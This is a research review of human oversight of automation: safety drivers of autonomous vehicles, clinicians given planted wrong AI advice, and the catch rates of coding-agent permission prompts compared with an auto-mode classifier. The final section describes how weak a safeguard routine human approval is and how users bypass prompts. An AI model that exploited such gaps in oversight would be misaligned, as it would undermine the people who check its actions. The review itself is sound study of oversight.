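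### Logs that leave out the kind of error

Even a record of the right system can mislead if it is too coarse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a program that checks each move a driving system proposes and either allows it or intervenes. Like a safety driver, the program can err by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. A coarse log gives the total number of errors but not how many were of each kind.

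Salako and Muhammad prove that the conservative method may not allow for the detail missing from such a log. Suppose the assessor assumes only that the program's total error rate can't fall below some tiny floor, and is fairly confident that the program meets its target. If the log includes the kind of each error, one error of either kind reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of clean operation afterward restores it. If the log omits the kind, later clean operation can restore the confidence after the same error, under the same assumptions.

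The difference arises because the assessor hasn't ruled out a program that meets its target and never makes one of the two kinds of error, such as missing a danger. In the worst case, all of the assessor's confidence rests on that possibility, and a single missed danger rules it out. A coarse log doesn't show which kind of error occurred, so the assessor can't tell that this has happened.

The gap is large even under milder assumptions. In one case, the assessor assumes that each kind of error occurs at least once in 10¹⁵ decisions, and starts out 90% sure that the program makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions. The program then makes some 900 billion correct decisions, followed by one error. If the kind of error is known, the program needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions before the assessor is 95% confident again, whereas the calculation gives about a thousandth of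 that number if the kind is unknown.

The drop to zero occurs partly because the assessor assumed so little, and a real assessor could often rule out a program that never makes one kind of error. But the result shows that a cautious calculation can't make up for details missing from the log. When no errors have occurred, the calculation gives the same result with a coarse log as with a detailed one.

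A log with no errors can also mislead because the calculation treats decisions as independent. Easy conditions tend to last, so an unreliable program can go a long time without an error. When Salako and Muhammad allow for some doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls as the error-free run gets longer.

If an assessor's log doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error, the recommended method is to calculate the confidence for every possible mix of them and use the lowest result. Recording the kind of each error is better but takes more work, including simulating what would have happened without each intervention.

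## Experiments with people watching automated vehicles

Researchers who stage a failure know it happened even if the driver doesn't notice. Experiments can therefore count the misses that intervention logs leave out and measure the catch rate directly. Most use driving simulators, and a few use test tracks. The participants are nearly always volunteers rather than trained safety drivers.

The results depend heavily on whether the car announces its failure. If the software detects that it can't continue, it can issue a takeover request, such as a spoken warning. In a silent failure, the software detects nothing wrong, perhaps because it has missed a pedestrian, and the car drives on. The driver has to notice the danger, realize the car won't respond to it, and act. Silent failures are the harder test of a safety driver, but most experiments have studied announced ones.

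### Drivers who saw the danger and still crashed

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers in total. The car drove itself reliably for 30 minutes while the driver supervised. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automated car gave no warning. The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and reminders during the drive had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

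The catch rate was therefore at most 72%. With only 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate runs from about 19% to 39%. Some drivers may have thought a garbage bag wasn't worth swerving for. If so, the crash rate overstates how many would have hit something dangerous.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they needed to act. A supervising driver has to guess whether the car has detected an obstacle, and waiting to find out uses up the time needed to avoid it. Safety drivers face the same problem, although a company can train them to intervene without waiting.

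The result also suggests a limit to what driver-monitoring cameras can achieve. A camera that tracks gaze can detect a driver looking at a phone, but it would probably have rated these 21 drivers as attentive.

Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, reports that nobody crashed in the same test-track event when the car issued a takeover request beforehand. With that warning, which drivers don't get in a silent failure, they were already steering for themselves when the object appeared, so they didn't have to guess what the car would do.

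In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested displays that could help with silent failures. They put 48 drivers in a moving simulator whose windshield display showed boxes around the objects the car had detected, the path it planned to take, both, or neither. A pedestrian without a box would be a sign that the software had missed them. After one practice failure, each driver faced six silent failures in a simulated city, in scenarios of about five minutes each. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. Drivers had about ten seconds between the first visible clue and the collision.

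Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures that the researchers counted, or about 85%. They did worse at night and when something initially hid the hazard. The type of display had no significant effect of its own on whether they took over. Drivers reported better awareness of the situation when the display showed boxes, and better awareness was associated with more takeovers. Showing the planned path increased their trust in the car. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

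The 85% success rate is probably too high. Any firm press of the brake or turn of the wheel before the collision counted as a success, and the simulator then skipped ahead as if the driver had avoided the hazard. The average lead time, apparently the time left before the collision, was 1.1 seconds. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 48 feet in that time and needs about 43 feet to stop under full braking on a dry road. Drivers who took over later than average might well have crashed. The rate also covers only 218 failures, although 48 drivers facing six each would have faced 288, and the missing ones could change the rate in either direction.

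Another approach is to keep the driver involved in the steering. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, gave 24 drivers virtual reality headsets and a steering wheel that could push back. Each driver made eight automated trips of under two minutes at 31 miles per hour. Each time, the car steered without warning toward a motorcycle that its software had supposedly missed. The researchers had told drivers to expect such errors. Drivers reacted faster and stayed further from a collision when they shared the steering with the car than when the car steered alone until they turned the wheel.

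This design would suit cars sold to the public better than test vehicles, because a company can't learn how well its car drives alone if a person is always helping to steer. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of being in control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. With either kind of vehicle, then, a company shouldn't judge how well its drivers supervise by how in control they feel.

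### Longer watches

Safety drivers work for much longer than the 30 minutes in Victor and colleagues' experiments. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether people become less vigilant as they supervise an automated car. According to ScienceBlog's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving*, 22 young adults spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, watching for hazards that the automation might fail to detect. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, and reacted more slowly. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, so the decline doesn't seem to have come from having too little to do.

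If a driver caught 90% of hazards at the start, a 30% fall would leave 63%. Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019) reports that in a follow-up experiment, participants' ability to respond to hazards fell by as much as 21% over 40 minutes. These figures are declines, not the share of real failures that people catch. Researchers can measure a decline within 40 minutes only if hazards appear far more often than a good robotaxi fails. In Koopman's model, people would supervise even less well if failures were rarer.

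Supervising also seems to be harder than driving. In a NASA experiment, people felt sleepier, showed more signs of nodding off and reacted more slowly when they supervised a car than when they drove it themselves. Lack of sleep made these differences larger. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, found that drivers began to respond to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when they supervised with their hands off the wheel than when they drove manually. So a good driving record isn't enough to show that someone will be a good safety driver.

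### Takeover times

The most common measure in this research is takeover time, which runs from the warning or the dangerous event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average of 2.72 seconds. A car going 30 miles per hour travels about 120 feet in that time.

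The averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same study show some of the reasons:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the driver must act | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | 0.29 seconds slower |
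| Receiving a takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so an average takeover time partly reflects how long they choose to take rather than how fast they can respond. Drivers are also quicker at a second takeover, so participants in experiments that repeat failures will probably respond faster than someone facing a first failure after months of smooth driving.

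Takeover times provide little evidence about silent failures. Only 34 of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected come from conditions without a takeover request. Those averages are shorter, at 2.40 seconds compared with 2.75 for conditions with a request, but studies with requests also tended to give drivers more distractions and more time. When researchers varied only the request, drivers took over faster when they received one.

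A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so average takeover time leaves out the drivers who missed the failure. If 30% of drivers missed a failure and the rest took over in an average of 2.72 seconds, the average would still be 2.72 seconds.

*Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019), a simulator study for the Mineta Transportation Institute, found that people can respond quickly but poorly. Of the 40 people recruited, four dropped out with motion sickness. The car drove itself along a highway for up to 30 minutes. Just before a bend, the automation shut off at 55 or 65 miles per hour, while a voice repeated "Danger! Take back control" and an icon appeared on the central screen.

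Everyone responded, and the most common time to start steering was about 1.3 seconds. Although all but one of the 36 drivers said they had taken over successfully, 69% drifted out of their lane. Their median maximum drift from the center of the lane was 3.8 feet after the takeover, compared with 1.8 feet when they had driven the bend manually beforehand. The average maximum drift was 3 feet at 55 miles per hour and 6.5 feet at 65.

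The result supports Koopman and Osyk's point that responding in time is not enough, because a study that recorded only when drivers first touched the wheel would have reported complete success. However, leaving the lane isn't the same as crashing, and losing the automation at the start of a bend is a severe test.

Half the participants said they never saw the icon. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster when requests included sounds or vibrations than when they were only visual. Few studies had compared the two, however. In test-track experiments, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also found that the most effective handovers included signals that drivers could hear or feel.

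### Volunteers and trained safety drivers

Trained safety drivers could have a much higher catch rate than these volunteers.

*Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on trained staff. The researchers studied all eight operators of a small automated bus service in Linköping, Sweden, who were professional bus drivers with four days of additional training from the shuttle manufacturers. The operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of an ordinary afternoon shift, on a route shared with pedestrians and cyclists. Operators failed to look left in 21% of the situations where the researchers judged that they should have. The figures were 38% for looking right and 58% for looking behind.

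Tiredness doesn't seem to explain this, because the operators were generally alert. In a separate two-month study, they reported being sleepy on only 1% of shifts, although 27% of shifts followed less than six hours of sleep. The shuttles averaged about 8 miles per hour, so operators may have felt they had plenty of time to react. Ahlström and colleagues staged no failures, so they couldn't test whether operators who missed glances would also miss failures. They also didn't compare the operators with untrained people, who might have looked around even less. But their study shows that professional experience and four days of training don't guarantee that operators will watch thoroughly.

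In a survey of paid safety operators in driverless taxis, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (2025) found that 43.8% felt bored and tired after an hour. A safety driver was aboard the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, though one crash can't show how often such drivers miss failures.

Better training and selection could still help. Researchers at the University of Nottingham compared drivers who had practiced a routine for taking back control with drivers who had only read an operating manual. After a takeover request, the trained group kept glancing at their phones or other tasks for an average of 1.8 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for the other group. *Highly automated driving*, a 2025 study of what predicts a successful takeover, found that working memory mattered most, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A company could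 test applicants for all three. Both studies concern announced failures, so they don't show that training or selection helps people notice unannounced ones.

Simulators may also make drivers look worse than they are. Pipkorn points out that participants know they can't get hurt, and that a simulator may lack the motion and visual cues that help people judge a real obstacle. In Pipkorn's own experiments, on test tracks and public roads, drivers who received an early takeover request generally handled later events about as well as in ordinary driving, whereas simulator studies had suggested much more serious problems. Pipkorn attributes the difference partly to the setting and partly to the timing of the warnings. The crashes in Victor and colleagues' experiments happened in real cars, so simulation can't explain them.

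Other features of the experiments probably make drivers look better at catching failures. Participants know they are in a study, and many have been told to expect a failure or have just practiced one. Wang and colleagues' drivers faced six failures in a single session, whereas a safety driver in a mature test program may go months without a dangerous one.

It is hard to say which of these influences is stronger, so neither the 72% nor the 85% is a good estimate for safety drivers. A company could get a better estimate by staging silent failures for its own drivers on a closed track, without telling them when the failures will happen. It would have to run these tests after long uneventful shifts as well as during training, and score whether drivers avoided the hazard rather than how soon they touched the wheel.

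### Remote operators

Recent experiments on remote operators mainly involve people who drive the car from a distance, rather than advise it as Waymo's remote assistants do. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, a 2025 study, identifies one of the main difficulties as the delay before the operator sees the car's movements. With a half-second delay, a car moving at 30 miles per hour is 22 feet farther along the road than it appears on the operator's screen.

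In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2025), 15 licensed drivers took over a simulated car through the console of a surgical robot, which restricted their view. Some alarms were false, so the drivers had to judge whether there was any danger. This is closer to a remote assistant's work, but alarms still signaled when to look. To measure a remote assistance center's catch rate, researchers would also need to count failures in which the car never requests help.

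## Experiments with clinicians given wrong AI advice

As with drivers, researchers can test clinicians who review an AI's advice by planting errors in it and recording how the clinicians respond.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given the errors averaged 73.3%, and the others averaged 84.9%. After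 statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The damage per error was probably larger, because both groups got good advice on three of the cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, those scores fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen an error.

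The trial measured a fall in accuracy, not how often physicians caught wrong advice. No group worked without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the first group. A physician in the second group who ignored every wrong recommendation would still have lacked that help. The scores also don't show how many wrong recommendations physicians rejected, since a physician can reject one wrong diagnosis and then choose another wrong one.

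### How often clinicians reject wrong advice

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, directly measured how often clinicians catch wrong AI advice. They asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendation in each of 21 short cases. In 11 of the cases, the recommendation contained a planted error. Participants rejected 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%).

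Participants had good reason to be suspicious, because the advice was wrong more than half the time, and after each case they learned whether it had been right and gained or lost points. They reported trusting the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody independently checked their credentials. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which may have raised the catch rate slightly.

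Two earlier experiments give catch rates for physicians reading medical images. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Among the 138 radiologists, 28% reached the right diagnosis in both of those cases and 28% in neither, so the other 44% must have reached it in one, for a catch rate of about 50%. The same calculation gives 38% for the 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine.

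Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied 27 radiologists reading mammograms. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Reviewers | Right answer despite wrong advice |
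|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues: radiologists | 50% |
| Gaube and colleagues: internal and emergency physicians | 38% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced radiologists | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced radiologists | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, all three of Dratsch's groups chose the right category about 80% of the time. A radiologist who picks the wrong category may still send the patient for the right tests, so not every error in the experiment would have caused harm.

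Editing a draft is more like routine sign-off than reading an X-ray is. In a study reported by Medical Economics, primary care physicians used AI drafts to answer patient messages, and most missed critical mistakes in the drafts.

Some cases are hard with or without advice, as in Alberdi and colleagues' mammography experiment, so a low catch rate doesn't show that the AI misled anyone. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) could separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the cases because they also tested clinicians without AI. They asked 259 hospital clinicians to decide whether to treat patients with acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The patients were based on real cases. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its predictions made the right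 decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians who made such decisions alone.

The experiment's main result is therefore a 12-point fall in accuracy. The 50% accuracy is also close to the rate at which clinicians caught the AI's mistakes, although about 11% of the predictions in this set were correct. Even clinicians uninfluenced by the AI's mistakes would have caught only about 62% of them. To catch more than that, a hospital has to make its reviewers better at the task itself or give them more information, as well as protect them from the AI's influence.

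Experience seems to protect reviewers somewhat. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that experts were less susceptible to wrong advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. These numbers are small, and Povyakalo and colleagues' reanalysis of mammography readers found the opposite pattern, with the performance of the most discriminating readers suffering most. Experts may be good at dismissing a false finding but worse at noticing something the software failed to mark, though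 neither study tested this.

All these rates come from cases in which the reviewers could not harm a patient. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that people may review cases less carefully online, which would make the rates too low. But the advice was wrong in a quarter to a half of the cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Reviewers would probably be less attentive if errors were rarer, as drivers are, so the rates could also be too high.

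### What counts as automation bias

Researchers usually attribute these results to automation bias. Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object that wrong advice from a human colleague is similarly harmful. They also argue that treating all AI advice with equal suspicion is the wrong remedy.

Gaube and colleagues tested the first claim directly. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The label did not significantly affect how often physicians reached the right diagnosis. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their diagnoses no less. So asking staff whether they distrust an AI won't reveal whether they resist its errors.

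This supports the objection, but the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the labels, and it tested only the labels. A real AI may write more persuasively than a colleague, or make mistakes that no colleague would. *Augmentation or erosion* considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes people more likely to accept errors, but found no study that tested this directly.

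The objection affects what the problem should be called more than it affects patient safety. If physicians defer to advice from any source, a physician who sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion is still a weak safeguard, and so would be a second human reader who sees the first reader's conclusion.

Automation bias also has several definitions, which produce very different rates. The strictest counts only cases where wrong advice overturns a correct judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The rate of such reversals was about 7%, in line with earlier rates of 6% to 11% in other specialties. Time pressure didn't make reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

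A looser definition counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong one, even if the clinician would have made the same mistake unaided. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of breast imaging with medical residents, uses this definition.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family physicians handled 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the physicians saw them in only some. The researchers did not plant the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see its advice and 39% of the time if they could not. The looser definition, which counts every match with visible wrong advice,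 would put automation bias at 56%, but seeing the advice accounts for at most the 17-point difference, which was not statistically significant.

A hospital deciding whether to rely on its reviewers needs to know what share of errors they miss for any reason, because a missed error harms the patient whether or not the AI caused the miss. The stricter measure, which counts only misses caused by the AI, helps the hospital decide whether to spend money on reducing the AI's influence. If most misses come from hard cases, training reviewers to resist the AI will achieve little.

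AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, distinguishes automation bias from confirmation bias and automation complacency. In confirmation bias, clinicians check an output less thoroughly because it fits what they already suspect. Automation complacency is the poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. Researchers can learn little about complacency from experiments in which a quarter or more of the advice is wrong, yet it may be the greater danger once an AI is good enough for a hospital to consider removing its reviewers.

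### The cost of suspicion

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's second claim is that clinicians shouldn't simply become more suspicious. Whether that is right depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose clinicians rejected the same shares of wrong and correct advice as Choudhury and colleagues' participants, but only 5 of every 100 recommendations were wrong. They would catch two or three of those five and reject about 16 of the 95 correct ones, or about six needless rejections for each error caught. A general warning to be careful would probably increase both the catches and the needless rejections.

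Needlessly rejecting the AI's advice can waste time or lead to a wrong diagnosis. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images alone and then saw the AI's answer. They disagreed with it in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In those cases, their final diagnosis was right 96% of the time when they accepted the AI's answer, but only 32% of the time when they rejected it. Overall, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 correct ones to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so most of these errors did not come from following bad advice.

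*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found a similar problem in a study of Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. The AI's correct advice led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in only about 8% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with.

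These results support the second claim for accurate systems, but not for the system in the Pakistani trial, which gave bad advice in half of one group's cases. More suspicion would almost certainly have helped there. Early in a deployment, a developer doesn't yet know the error rate, so it can't tell reviewers exactly how suspicious to be. Reviewers need to get better at telling good advice from bad, but a general warning changes only how readily they reject advice.

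### Comparing the remedies

The most obvious way to help clinicians tell good advice from bad is to explain the AI's predictions, since they might spot a flaw in its reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an earlier trial, published in 2023, with patients who also had acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models. The trial measured the clinicians' accuracy rather than how often they caught the AI's errors.

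Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats of explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases, with or without help from OpenAI's GPT-4. Some radiologists saw only a diagnosis, others a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and others step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place and recorded how often radiologists repeated them. This is close to a catch rate, although a radiologist who avoids the AI's mistake may still make a different one.

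A third approach is for the AI to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong and tell the clinician it has done so, which Jabbour and colleagues (2025) tested. Clinicians can also form their own view before they see the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians use an AI either before or after making their own diagnosis. The researchers planted no errors and measured only diagnostic performance.

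| Remedy | Result when the AI was wrong | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of predictions, compared with none | Accuracy 63.9% instead of 61.7% (not significant) | Accuracy 77.4% instead of 75.9% with an unbiased AI |
| Step-by-step reasoning, compared with a bare diagnosis | Radiologists repeated the mistake 30% of the time instead of 25–31% | Accuracy 7.2 points higher |
| List of possible diagnoses, compared with a bare diagnosis | Radiologists repeated the top-listed mistake 63–80% of the time instead of 25–31% | Accuracy about 2.5 points lower |
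| Withholding doubtful predictions, compared with showing them | Accuracy 55% instead of 50% | Not reported |
| Own view first, compared with AI first | Not measured | Score 82% instead of 85% (not significant) |

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* is the source of the figures for the 2023 trial, and it also reports that clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. Explanations therefore recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points lost with the biased AI. In the 2025 experiment, withholding predictions recovered about 5 of the 12 points lost.

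Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Their figures give little support for this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning were about as likely to repeat a wrong diagnosis as those who saw only the diagnosis. Part of the overall gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it didn't. In the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. The list of diagnoses seems harmful, perhaps because radiologists who see four alternatives assume that someone has already considered them. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the format.

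Withholding the AI's wrong predictions reduced unneeded treatment but not missed treatment. Clinicians working alone gave an unneeded treatment in 40% of the cases where the patient didn't need it. This rose to 55% when they saw wrong predictions and was 41% when those predictions were withheld. Clinicians working alone missed 31% of needed treatments, compared with 41% when they saw wrong predictions and 42% when those predictions were withheld. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may be the more dangerous mistake for these patients.

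The experiment also made withholding look easier than it is, because the researchers used the right answers to choose which predictions to hide. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, and it will show some of its most confident mistakes.

A milder version of the same idea is to show how confident the AI is. Gaube and colleagues recommend this because physicians in their experiment were less confident when they gave a wrong diagnosis, so a warning might reach people who already have doubts. This finding is a reason to test confidence displays, but it doesn't measure their effect. A display would also need to show low confidence when the AI is wrong, so it would not flag the errors the AI makes with high confidence, which are the ones that most need catching.

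Everett and colleagues found no advantage in overall scores when clinicians formed a view before seeing the AI's, although this order should limit the AI's influence. Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps. This is unsurprising, because the AI alone scored higher than clinicians using ordinary resources, so deferring to it usually helped. The experiment can't show which order is better for catching errors. Among the clinicians who went first, scores on final diagnoses and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%.

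The experiment did show a risk in having the clinician answer first, because in this system the AI could then see that answer before giving its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The clinician's answer seems to have influenced the AI, which made the AI's agreement less useful as a second opinion. A hospital could avoid this by recording both answers before either side sees the other's.

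The evidence on training is weaker. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training didn't fully protect physicians from errors, but every participant was trained, so the trial can't show how much the training helped. In Jabbour and colleagues' 2025 experiment, withholding predictions raised missed treatments by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, which could explain the difference.

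Practice with feedback may not be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. All the patients were equally sensitive, and the physicians could have learned this from the results of each treatment, but they struggled to do so. In real care, feedback is usually slower and less clear.

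A hospital can also make it easier to reject bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. They weren't clinicians, but the same could easily happen to a physician who can approve a prescription with one click but has to write an explanation to refuse it.

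## People approving an agent's actions: an experiment and usage records

A coding agent that asks before each action can show its user dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it also published an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous command under these conditions.

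### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

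The testers refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like declining vigilance, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Tiredness explains only a small part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter sessions or regular breaks would therefore not have made them a reliable safeguard.

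Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the classifier blocked (800) and how many only the tester blocked (6), which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **The tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

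A company could use both checks, but the person would add little. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed (5%; middle column of counts), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). If the two checks had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's raises the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

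Strigini and colleagues described the same pattern for mammograms, where readers tended to miss the cancers that the tool missed. Some commands were probably hard for anyone to recognize as dangerous from their text. A developer who used the testers' overall rate of 13.6% to predict how well they would back up the classifier would overestimate it almost threefold.

The calculation assumes that the person still answers every prompt. Someone who saw only a few prompts a day, for the actions the classifier was least sure about, might read them more carefully. Anthropic didn't test that arrangement.

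### How far to trust the 13.6%

The catch rate may be too low because the testers had little to lose. They may reasonably have thought that deleting files in a test environment didn't matter, and would perhaps have been more careful with a year of their own work. Other features of the experiment would make the rate too high. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and every session contained a command chosen to be clearly dangerous. Real users go much longer between dangerous commands, and some of those commands look ordinary.

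Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers let the agent work longer without interruption. If the dangerous commands resembled the ones Anthropic's engineers had in mind when they built the classifier, the 89% is too high as well.

More fundamentally, the announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the testers and the classifier each refused in the experiment, so readers can't tell which was better at distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones.

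Still, real users would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as these testers did to match the classifier's score. The experiment is strong evidence that routine prompts are a weak safeguard, but it is less reliable as a measure of how weak they are.

### What users do with their prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them. That may be right, but a high approval rate could also mean that few prompts are dangerous. If one in a thousand were, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts.

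A comparison with plans is more informative. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, so the same people are willing to refuse the agent when they have something substantial to judge. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught a failure.

Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. About half of command-line users of Claude Code have written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such decisions. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals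 as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A program that learned from a tired user's clicks when to stop asking would keep allowing actions the user had approved without paying attention.

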